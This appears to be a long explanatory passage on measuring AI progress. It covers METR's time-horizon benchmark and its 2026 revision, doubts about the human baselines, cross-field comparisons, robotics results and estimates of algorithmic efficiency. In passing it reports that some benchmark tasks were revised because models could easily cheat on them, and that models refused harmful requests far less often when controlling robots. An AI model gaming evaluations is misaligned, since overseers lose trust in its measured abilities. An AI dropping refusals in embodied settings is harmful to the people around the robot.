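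### The 2026 revision

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. It also switched to different testing software. On the old tasks, this switch alone lowered the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, but that of Claude Opus 4.5 by only 7%.

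| Model | Original horizon (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | 95% range, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

Most of the new estimates are within the old ranges of uncertainty, though the estimate for a later version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just below its old range. The estimates fell for the early models and rose for the later ones, which makes the trend steeper. Between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the original figures and 6.5 times on the revised ones. The revision shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024.

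The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, though METR reused earlier results for the oldest models instead of retesting them. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold. Determining whether the trend really changed requires a separate statistical test.

METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and so show a slightly different trend. METR had no rigid rule for choosing tasks.

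### When models outran the longest tasks

Version 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had human completion times for only five of them. Three weeks after the release, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts that model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but wrote in March that the benchmark was already nearly saturated.

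The range is so wide because the 50% point had moved to lengths at which there were hardly any tasks. Suppose a model passes 80% of 4-hour tasks, the longest available, and 94% of 15-minute tasks. Its odds of success fall fourfold as length rises sixteenfold, so $\beta$ is 0.5 and the curve reaches 50% at 64 hours, far beyond any task the model attempted. If it had passed 98.5% of the 15-minute tasks instead, $\beta$ would be 1 and the horizon would be 16 hours, three quarters shorter despite the better performance.

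Similarly, in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), changing Opus 4.6's few failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9. METR had also made a curve-fitting mistake that favoured shallow slopes. Correcting it on 3 March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The shape of the curve affects the 80% horizon even more. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon, whereas Kwa and colleagues had found a ratio of about one fifth. But much of this difference probably comes from how the curve was fitted. METR also tried giving all models the same slope, which predicted held-back results better than any of the other curves. With that shared slope, the 50% horizon is about 8 hours 20 minutes and the 80% horizon about 1 hour 35 minutes, which is again about a fivefold gap.

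A handful of tasks can also change the result. When METR dropped the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few RE-Bench problems on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. On one of them, its success rate was 100%, compared with zero for Opus 4.5. *How to game the METR plot* had warned that a developer could lengthen a model's horizon by getting a few long tasks right through luck or overfitting. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR thinks the high scores are legitimate and treats the drop as a sign of how noisy the estimates are when they depend on so few tasks.

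On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours. METR needed longer tasks, but these are expensive to make. A commenter in *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* estimates that collecting even the incomplete set of human times for HCAST and RE-Bench took several researcher-years.

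METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. It reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At the original pace of one doubling every seven months, the 50 minutes of February 2025 would have grown to only six or seven hours by November 2026. The tasks are different, and the human times for the longest ones are estimates, but a gap that large is hard to explain by the change of tasks alone.

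### Converting capability scores into hours

Ho and colleagues also linked their capability scale to METR's horizons. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, quotes their formula for the horizon in minutes of a model with capability $C$:

$$h=e^{\,3.69C-4.58}.$$

GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, which gives a time horizon of 181 minutes, between METR's original estimate of 138 and its revised one of 214. The horizon doubles when capability rises by $\ln 2/3.69=0.19$ units, or about 4.5 points on the Epoch index. At the frontier's pace of 0.55 units a year, that takes about four months. Uncertainty in the pace alone gives a range of 3.4 to 5.0 months.

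This agrees well with METR's 131 days, but it isn't independent evidence, because Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to METR's horizons. The formula accounted for 85% of the variation among models held back from the fit ($R^2=0.85$), compared with a median of 62% for formulas based on a single benchmark. But both measures rise steadily over time, so a better test is whether the formula can separate models released at about the same time.

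The formula is only a rough guide by that standard. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 have almost the same index score, so the formula gives about three hours for each, but METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was over five hours in January 2026. For Astra, which scores 166 on the index, the formula gives 36 hours, close to the working week reported in November. That is a good match for a formula from 2025, though the index and METR's tasks have both changed since.

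Converted scores are most useful where METR has no reliable measurement, but that is also where they are hardest to check. In April 2026, Donahue used a similar fit to predict a horizon of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos, almost exactly the length at which METR's measurements became unreliable.

### How accurate are the human times?

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR could not get valid human times for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. METR calculates that 80% of timed attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. The longest listed times are likely to be overestimates, because overestimating a task's time makes it more likely to rank among the longest. A simulation suggested that correcting for this would shorten Opus 4.6's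 horizon by 25–40%, though METR warns that the correction is very uncertain.

Failed attempts create a bias in the other direction. People succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST tasks, and METR's average leaves out the failed attempts, many of which would presumably have needed more time to succeed. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that accounting for the failures lengthens the models' horizons by 28–47%.

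Neither problem has much effect on the growth rate. If every human completion time is too long by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons 2.3-fold in either direction, but doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that varies with task length could affect the growth rate more. For instance, if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look too short. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

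Even perfectly measured human times might be a poor measure of how hard a task is for AI. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs almost steadily. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than METR's curve did.

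They do not dispute that the horizons grew exponentially. But GPT-4 was near the bottom of the flat stretch, at about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above it two years later, so some of the growth in between may represent quite small gains in ability.

### Clean tasks and real work

Most of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, so its results may not apply to other fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) addressed this objection and found that time horizons also grew exponentially in several other fields, though their lengths differed greatly.

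The tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored by a program. Kwa and colleagues rated them on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves. This suggests that the usual horizon overstates what models can do on messy work, but that its growth rate may still apply. The evidence is limited because even METR's messier tasks had automatic scoring.

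Automatic scoring can miss flaws in AI's work. METR asked the people who maintain software projects to review AI-written changes that had passed all the tests in SWE-bench Verified, and they would have rejected about half. In November METR added tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

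Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. At 80% success, the horizons he derives from capability scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. The comparison uses converted scores rather than METR's own measurements, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's, so the exact ratios don't mean much. But the gaps are large enough to make benchmark horizons unreliable for predicting what a model will do unsupervised in an ordinary job. If the difference in growth rates continues, it will be a more serious problem for METR's trend than the difference in level.

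### Pass marks and budgets

METR counts each attempt as a pass or a fail, and sets a pass mark where a task produces a continuous score. If the pass mark for a program is a 30-fold speed-up, a 29-fold speed-up fails. This scoring makes horizons very sensitive to reliability. Suppose a model has the same small chance $\lambda$ of ruining its work in each minute of a task. Its chance of finishing a task of length $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$, which falls to 50% at $t=0.69/\lambda$. Halving $\lambda$ doubles the horizon, even if the model gains no new skills. Kwa and colleagues thought that greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes were among the main reasons horizons had grown.

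In this simple model the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% one, but in METR's data it is a fifth or less. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, which take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* points out that "80% success" is therefore ambiguous. It could refer to a task of average difficulty for its length or to one picked at random, and these give different horizons. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result.

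People and models also worked under different limits. According to the review of the published paper, people had to stop after eight hours and earned bonuses for speed or success. Models had no time limit and could produce a generous amount of text. The eight-hour limit may have made it harder to collect human times for the longest tasks, where METR needed them most. METR now limits both time and text for models, and checks whether the text limit was high enough. A horizon still doesn't show whether the model cost more or less than the person, but METR has surveyed alternative measures that account for spending.

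### What a four-hour horizon does not mean

A model's four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks would take a person, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The figure applies only to tasks like METR's, so it does not mean that the model can do half of everything that people do in four hours.

The comparison is with a skilled newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, rather than an employee who knows the project. On a small set of problems in METR's software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor four hours would take a maintainer 13 to 48 minutes.

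A model with a four-hour horizon also can't necessarily complete a week's work divided into four-hour pieces. If a project has ten pieces and each has an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is about 0.1%. Checking each piece and retrying the failures would help a great deal if the failures were random. But if the model fails every time on a third of the tasks at its horizon, as GPT-5 did, a person will have to do those pieces.

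## How can progress in different subfields be compared?

METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks, but AI also includes vision, language, games, planning and robotics. Researchers in these subfields use different tests and often different units. Vision researchers report the share of images a system labels correctly, game programmers report Elo ratings, and roboticists usually report how often a robot finishes its task. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists separate benchmarks for planning, mathematics, software and robotics.

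Scores on different benchmarks aren't comparable, even when they are all percentages. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites one-year gains of 48.9 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 67.3 points on the programming benchmark SWE-bench. The size of a gain depends on how hard the questions are, so these figures don't show that AI improved more at programming than at science. The problem also arises within robotics. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* reports that by early 2026 the top method succeeded 89.4% of the time on RLBench, a set of simulated robot tasks, while the top team on BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulation of 1,000 household activities, completed only 12.4%.

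The choice of scale can also make progress look slow in a subfield near its ceiling. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) withdrew a claim that progress in image recognition was slowing, because the slowdown disappeared on a logarithmic scale of error rates.

### Four common yardsticks

One remedy is to compare each score with a human score. If guessing scores $s_0$, people score $s_H$ and a system scores $s$, then

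$$h=\frac{s-s_0}{s_H-s_0}$$

is 0 for guessing and 1 for human level. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. In late 2023 experts scored 65% and the best model 39%, which gives an $h$ of 0.35. If the mistakes that the experts themselves identified don't count against them, their score rises to 74% and $h$ falls to 0.29.

The choice of people can matter much more than that. Margondai and colleagues describe a test on difficult medical cases in which an AI system got 80–85.5% right and 21 physicians averaged 20%. But the physicians were generalists, and the researchers didn't let them use search engines or consult colleagues. The time limit matters too. On the machine-learning problems in RE-Bench, the top agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. A ranking of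 subfields by $h$ therefore depends partly on which people were tested and under what conditions.

AI Impacts (2020) instead asked how long AI took to cross the range of human performance. The table includes figures from *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020).

| Skill | Range crossed | Years |
|---|---|---|
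| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 |
| StarCraft (a video game) | Beginner to high professional | About 21 |
| ImageNet | Untrained to trained person | 3 |

The time AI takes to cross the range of human performance is $W/r$, where $W$ is the width of the range and $r$ is the speed of progress, so a short crossing may only mean that the range is narrow. Amateur Go grades span 36 steps, from 30 kyu for beginners to 7 dan. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that programs gained about one step a year for three decades, so they needed more than 30 years to cross that range. By contrast, the two people who practised on ImageNet were only about seven percentage points apart, and systems closed that gap quickly.

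Data on weaker players are also scarce. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* was meant to measure crossing times for several tasks but largely switched to another question, partly because developers had tested some programs only against experts. Margondai and colleagues find that recent systems have often gone from well below expert level to at or above it in one or two years. Because they don't measure from beginner level, this isn't directly comparable with the much longer time for chess.

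Doubling time needs no human comparison. If a quantity grows from $x_0$ to $x_1$ between times $t_0$ and $t_1$, it doubles every

$$T_2=\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(x_1/x_0)}\,(t_1-t_0).$$

Subfields can be compared by doubling time when the quantities measured have a true zero, such as speed or task length, and grow roughly exponentially. Doubling time doesn't show the level of progress, so two subfields can have the same doubling time even if one is a hundred times behind the other. The comparison also treats doublings of different things as equal, although doubling a program's speed may be much easier than doubling the length of task it can complete.

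The last yardstick converts better software into the hardware improvement that would have given the same gain. Suppose the old program would need a computer $k$ times faster to match the new one, and that computers became $H$ times faster over the same period. The software gain, relative to the hardware gain, is

$$R=\frac{\ln k}{\ln H}.$$

An $R$ of 1 means both contributed equally. This lets researchers compare a chess program with a physics simulation, but they need to know how much the old program would gain from faster hardware. Those gains often shrink as computers get faster, and some old programs couldn't match their successors on any computer anyone could build.

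### Grace's six domains

Grace wrote her study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She wanted to know how quickly an AI might improve once its intelligence depended on its algorithms, so she looked at how existing algorithms had improved. She called the result a collection of "first glances" at areas with readily available data.

| Domain | Progress | Contribution of hardware |
|---|---|---|
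| Boolean satisfiability | 5–15% a year | Little, as hardware was nearly constant |
| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year for four decades | About half, but very uncertain |
| Go | About one stone (grade) a year for three decades | About half |
| Physics simulation | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | Record grew by 5.5 digits a year for two decades | Unclear |
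| Mixed integer programming | Speed doubled about every year | None in the main test |
| Machine learning | Shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | Not estimated |

Chess and Go count as one domain, game playing. Grace concluded that gains from better algorithms had been roughly 50–100% as large as those from hardware, and that progress was usually fairly smooth over several years.

Boolean satisfiability (SAT) has the most detailed data. Solving a SAT problem means determining whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Programs that solve these problems compete regularly, and Grace analysed 190,074 timings from the competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011. Her main comparison used 189 cases in which a practical or handcrafted problem appeared in two consecutive competitions. For each case, she divided the fastest time in the later competition, $T_1$, by the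 fastest time in the earlier one, $T_0$, and averaged these ratios.

She didn't compare total times because the slowest problems would have dominated them. If a new program solves one problem in 0.1 seconds instead of one second but still takes 1,000 seconds on another, the total time falls by less than 0.1%. The average ratio of new to old times, which gives both problems equal weight, is 0.55. The last column below converts her ratios into doubling times.

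| Period | Average $T_1/T_0$ | Reduction in time per year | Speed doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2009 | 0.75 | 13% | 4.8 years |
| 2009–2011 | 0.41 | 36% | 1.6 years |
| Both | 0.65 | 19% | 3.2 years |

The 19% is $1-\sqrt{0.65}$, since each comparison spans two years. It is higher than the 5–15% in Grace's summary, which seems to understate her results. If computers doubled in speed every two years, $R$ is $\ln(1/0.65)/\ln 2=0.62$, within her range of 50–100%. But $R$ is 0.42 for the first two years and 1.29 for the next two, so two consecutive measurements in a single domain differ by more than the width of that range. The organisers also changed computers in 2011, but Grace thought the change was too small to explain the difference.

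The mix of problems also affects the average. Times fell by 9% a year on problems that initially took less than a second, and by 24% a year on those that took more than 100 seconds. Choosing problems afterwards has a far larger effect. One researcher collected examples to show how fast SAT programs had improved, and the time to solve one example fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001.

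The chess estimate is uncertain because nobody knew exactly how much a faster computer helps. By one estimate, a sixfold increase in speed let a program look one move deeper and added 200 Elo points, or about 77 points per doubling. Grace's analysis of a 2008 hardware change suggested 30 points per doubling at most. If speed doubled every two years, hardware contributed 39 of the 50 points gained each year on the first estimate and no more than 15 on the second. The higher figure came from weaker programs, which gain more from extra speed. For factoring, Grace couldn't separate the effects of hardware and algorithms, because the computing time behind each record had grown about 10,000-fold since 1990.

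The choice of domains probably biased the results upwards. Mixed integer programming, which finds the best plan when some quantities have to be whole numbers, such as a number of lorries, had attracted attention because it was progressing very fast, as tests of successive versions of one program on 1,852 problems showed. If speed doubled every year while hardware took two years to double, $R$ would be 2, well above Grace's range. Her physics data came from a report that argued for more support for large simulations. The report included one class of simulations in which faster computers had brought a 1,000-fold gain by 1995 and better algorithms a further ten-million-fold gain, which gives an $R$ of 2.3.

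Grace advised treating many of her estimates as optimistic and warned that easily measured qualities may improve faster than others. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeated the 50–100% figure "with low confidence".

A subfield's past pace can be a poor guide to its future, as machine learning shows. Programs that work out the grammar of sentences had improved from 90% accuracy in 1992 to only 93.2% in 2008, though on different tests. The computer scientist Ernest Davis told Grace's colleague that progress in language tasks became very hard after the easier improvements, and had written that programs for vision and language tended to level off well below human ability. Neural networks were already making that judgement out of date in vision, and they did the same in language within a few years.

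### A wider sample of algorithms

More systematic sampling avoids some of the bias towards famous successes. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 "families" of algorithms, each of which solves one underlying problem, such as sorting a list. They included a family if a textbook author thought it important enough to discuss.

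They measured progress by how the number of steps an algorithm needs grows with the size of the input, $n$. A simple sorting method takes about $n^2$ steps in the worst case, and a better one about $n\log_2 n$. The better method needs about 100 times fewer steps for a list of 1,000 items, 50,000 times fewer for a million and 33 million times fewer for a billion. The same discovery can therefore be a modest or an enormous advance, depending on the amount of data.

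| Size of problem | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The medians don't show how much the families differ. Just under half barely improved, even on large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. In the second group, the first known method for each problem took exponentially many steps and a later one didn't. Because the rates vary so much, an average rate of algorithmic progress is close to the actual rate for very few algorithms.

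Sherry and Thompson also found that algorithm families improved in rare, large steps, whereas Grace's domains mostly improved gradually. These findings are compatible because Grace studied working programs, which developers can keep speeding up with small changes, while Sherry and Thompson counted only discoveries that changed how the work grows with $n$. They ignored constant factors, so making a program three times faster on every input would not count as progress. When they reconstructed those factors for 65% of the families, the results hardly changed.

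Their survey is a poor guide to machine learning, however, because it covers only methods that guarantee an exact answer, and a neural network that recognises photographs does not. Even the faster SAT programs in Grace's data might not count, since a program can improve greatly on practical problems without improving in the worst case.

### Similar speeds, different levels

According to Margondai and colleagues, METR's 2025 cross-domain study found that time horizons doubled at broadly similar rates in nine benchmark domains. But horizons for computer use, in which a model operates ordinary programs through the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks.

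If two domains grow at the same rate, this ratio corresponds to a delay. A domain that is $G$ times behind and doubles every $T_2$ months has a lag of $T_2\log_2 G$ months. With a doubling time of seven months, a 40-fold gap is a lag of about three years, and a 100-fold gap is a lag of almost four. These figures describe delays behind software and are not forecasts, because a new method or a lack of data could change either growth rate.

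The length of the tasks AI can complete varies even among tasks that look simple. Epoch AI's *Where Is My Ten Minute AGI* cites OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks that take people a median of about 112 seconds. People completed around 73% of them, and the best systems at the time completed a little over 40%. Newer models have passed that score. Yet AI could already find information quickly in texts that would take most people days to read. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a single horizon for "AI" would mean little.

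### Robotics in 2026

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, February 2026) compared robots by how close they were to practical use. Its scale has five grades, and the table gives examples of four.

| Task | Grade |
|---|---|
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research stage |
| Connect cables inside a PC case | Significant limits in the lab |
| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in the lab |
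| Pick up varied items in a warehouse | Production deployment |

Robots that mainly needed to navigate were already delivering food and inspecting infrastructure. For most other work, the main obstacle was handling new objects and places, which few demonstrations tested. A scale like this is more useful to a buyer than a benchmark percentage, but the steps between grades aren't equal, so it can't measure how fast robotics is progressing.

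General-purpose models then improved sharply. Grid Robotics' *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) collects results from the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. On RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark, Astra had written instructions for the tasks but no training on them. It scored 22.48%, higher than any of the 40 publicly listed systems built for robots. A model from the previous generation had scored 0.88% with the same controls. Astra reached 92.1% on RoboMME, which tests memory, but only 19.0% on RobotWorld, which covers a much wider range of tasks. It solved none of RobotWorld's 11 tasks that involve moving on legs or wheels.

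These scores are hard to turn into a rate of progress. Different teams reported scores from 22.48% to 85.0% for Astra on RoboDojo, depending on the tools, guidance and number of steps they allowed. Many simulations also pause while the model computes. On difficult routes in RT-Safe, a test of moving through a city, eight models succeeded safely 19.8% of the time when the simulation paused and 0.7% when it kept running. In one test on a real robot, tasks took about 100 times as long as they take a person.

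Grid Robotics explains the lag by four conditions that favour AI in software:

- The model can read the situation and act on it directly, usually as text.
- A program can quickly check whether the result is right.
- There is plenty of data to learn from.
- Developers can cheaply copy and reset the environment.

Computer use meets the first condition less fully because the model has to work with pixels and clicks. Robotics has trouble meeting any of the four. For instance, 50 people took a year to collect DROID, which contains only about 350 hours of robot activity. Progress can be fast where simulation is accurate. For example, a four-legged robot learned to walk over rough ground in about 20 minutes of training across thousands of simulated copies. The explanation fits the known cases well, but Grid Robotics chose the conditions after seeing which fields had advanced. Using them to predict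 which field will catch up next would be a better test.

Some weaknesses aren't specific to one subfield. In July 2026 Mantell and Stewart reported on a benchmark in which models play a complex board game repeatedly, and Epoch AI found little evidence that the models learned from experience. Human experts still lead on fluid intelligence, but *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* projects from a linear trend that AI will pass the top human groups in 2027 and 2028.

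### Are subfields still useful units?

Subfields roughly correspond to abilities, the middle level of Brundage's hierarchy. He recognised that the match was imperfect, because subfield boundaries reflect decades of idiosyncratic decisions by researchers. He suggested starting from clusters such as language, perception, social interaction and high-level cognition, but even these overlap. Progress in machine learning, for example, also improves language processing.

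When Brundage wrote in 2015, research teams usually built separate systems for vision, language and games. Today the same model can prove theorems, write software and control a robot, so a subfield is better understood as a group of tasks than as a group of systems. Such a group is useful if performance on one task predicts performance on the others. Epoch AI's benchmark rankings agree somewhat more within categories than between them, and Burnham's component analysis also separated programming from vision and mathematics.

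Robotics looks more like several abilities than one. The Robot Intelligence Index combines 22 benchmarks. Of the 23 models that rank in the top three on at least one benchmark, 13 rank in the bottom half on another. Replacing a few of the benchmarks could easily change the direction of a single trend for robotics.

Brundage's interaction terms address whether separate abilities combine in one system. He gave no equation, but his proposal amounts to something like

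$$Q=\sum_i w_i a_i+\sum_{i<j}c_{ij}\,a_i a_j,$$

where $Q$ is performance on a whole job, $a_i$ is the level of each ability, $w_i$ is its importance and $c_{ij}$ is the positive or negative effect of combining two abilities. He took the idea from psychologists who explain general intelligence in people by abilities that strengthen one another.

In HumanCLAW, a model has to direct a simulated human body through buildings. The best model found its target in 64.9% of attempts but completed the task in only 16.8%. If it had always found the target but done no better at the rest of the task, it would have completed about 26%. The model failed mainly because it lost track of its own body, so better object recognition would have helped much less than one might expect from a vision benchmark.

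Adding an ability can also make a system worse. EmbodiedSkillBench gave models ready-made skills for perceiving and moving objects. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to rely on these skills, its success rate rose from 11% to 63%, but Astra's fell from 92% to 61%. Astra recovered to 85% when it could choose which skills to use. Other researchers found that six models refused 72% of harmful requests in text but only 18% when they were controlling a real robot. Good scores on the separate parts of a job may not carry over to the whole job, so anyone who wants to know whether AI can do it has to test all of it together.

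General models also make it harder to explain progress within a subfield. Grace could estimate how much faster computers had contributed to chess because chess programs used their hardware only for chess. When one training run improves a model at chess, programming and robotics, there is no obvious way to divide the computing power among them. Researchers can still measure results in each subfield, but they have to count the inputs for the whole model.

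## How much progress came from computing power, better methods and research effort?

Analysts usually explain the progress of general models by separating training compute from the methods that turn compute into ability. Those methods come from research effort, which includes people, experiments and, increasingly, AI agents.

### Effective compute

To compare compute with methods, researchers express better methods as extra compute. If a developer can match last year's model with a third of the training compute, each operation now does the work of three. *Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by this efficiency:

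$$F_{\text{eff}}=A\,F,$$

where $F$ is training compute and $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, set to 1 for the methods of some base year. Algorithmic progress is growth in $A$.

Because the two factors multiply, their shares of the growth come from logarithms. If compute grows $f$-fold a year and efficiency grows $a$-fold, the share due to methods is

$$\frac{\ln a}{\ln a+\ln f}.$$

Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's records. If efficiency also tripled every year, effective compute would grow 12.9-fold a year, and better methods would account for 43% of the growth.

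These shares are only bookkeeping because, as Brundage pointed out, researchers with less compute would also have found fewer good methods.

### Two inputs that rose together

Compute and methods have both improved fairly steadily for more than a decade, so a chart of capability over time can't show how much each contributed. Ho and colleagues related the capability score from their "Rosetta Stone" model to training compute with the formula

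$$C=k\ln F+b,$$

where $k$ is the effect of compute on capability and $b$ is the quality of the methods. Capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. If compute grew 4.3-fold a year, it contributed $k\ln 4.3=1.46k$ units, and methods contributed the rest. Dividing the rest by $k$ and taking the exponential converts it into a yearly saving in compute. The table does this for three possible values of $k$.

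| $k$ | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain from methods | Compute needed for a fixed capability falls by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 57 times a year |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 3.6 times a year |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 1.5 times a year |

All three rows fit the trend exactly, although the implied pace of algorithmic progress differs almost 40-fold.

Separating the effects of better hardware and better software requires cases where one changed without the other. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment of this kind on SAT solvers. Computer scientists ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems, so two decades of better software had helped about as much as two decades of better hardware. The equivalent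 experiment on frontier AI would be extremely expensive, because it would mean training a 2019 design with the compute of a 2026 model.

### Early estimates for images and text

Hernandez and Brown avoided the problem by holding performance fixed at AlexNet's level. They found that the compute needed to reach it fell 44-fold over seven years, which is 1.7-fold a year, or a halving about every 15 months.

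This method needs no estimate of $k$, but someone has to choose the performance level. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* shows results from Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's 2022 study of image recognition, in which the halving time varied up to tenfold depending on the level chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore fitted a statistical model to all levels together, which gave a halving time of nine months. They also divided the credit for the gains among methods, compute and data using Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Methods accounted for 25–70% of the gains, compute for 30–55% and data for 10–30%.

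Ho, Besiroglu and their co-authors applied the same approach to language. They started from a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it learns from, and let both become more effective over time:

$$L=\frac{u}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-\gamma t}+\frac{v}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-\delta t}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the amount of training text, $t$ is the year, and the other letters are constants to estimate. One year of progress has the same effect as multiplying $N$ by $e^{\gamma/\alpha}$ and $D$ by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. Training compute is roughly proportional to $N$ times $D$, so each year of progress multiplies efficiency by the product of these two factors.

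They fitted this to about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on standard collections of text. The models spanned more than eight orders of magnitude of compute, which helps to separate the effects of scale and time. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% range 5 to 14 months), a 2.8-fold reduction each year (range 1.8 to 5.3). Growth in compute still contributed more than better methods over the period.

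The separation is still imperfect, because researchers who had more compute also tended to have newer methods. Gundlach and colleagues take the total gain implied by the 2024 study to be about 22,000-fold. They cite an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this overlap between compute and methods could make the gain ten times smaller. Spread over 11 years, that correction would lower the annual gain only from about 2.5-fold to 2.0-fold.

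### The 2025 estimate and its wide range

The text study measured only pretraining, so it missed improvements from later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. In 2025 Ho and colleagues instead used their capability scores, which reflect every stage of training.

To estimate $k$, they looked for models that a developer had trained at several sizes with the same methods and data. Within such a family, $b$ should stay the same, so any difference in capability should come from compute. They had enough data for only three families, all from Meta, with four models in each. The average $k$ was 0.168. They then used it to calculate $b$ for other models, and found that $b$ rose by 0.297 a year among models at the frontier. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

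$$\exp\!\left(\frac{0.297}{0.168}\right)=e^{1.77}\approx 6.$$

The range around this figure is 1 to 50. The table shows why, and also gives an estimate of the share of progress due to better methods if compute grew 4.3-fold a year.

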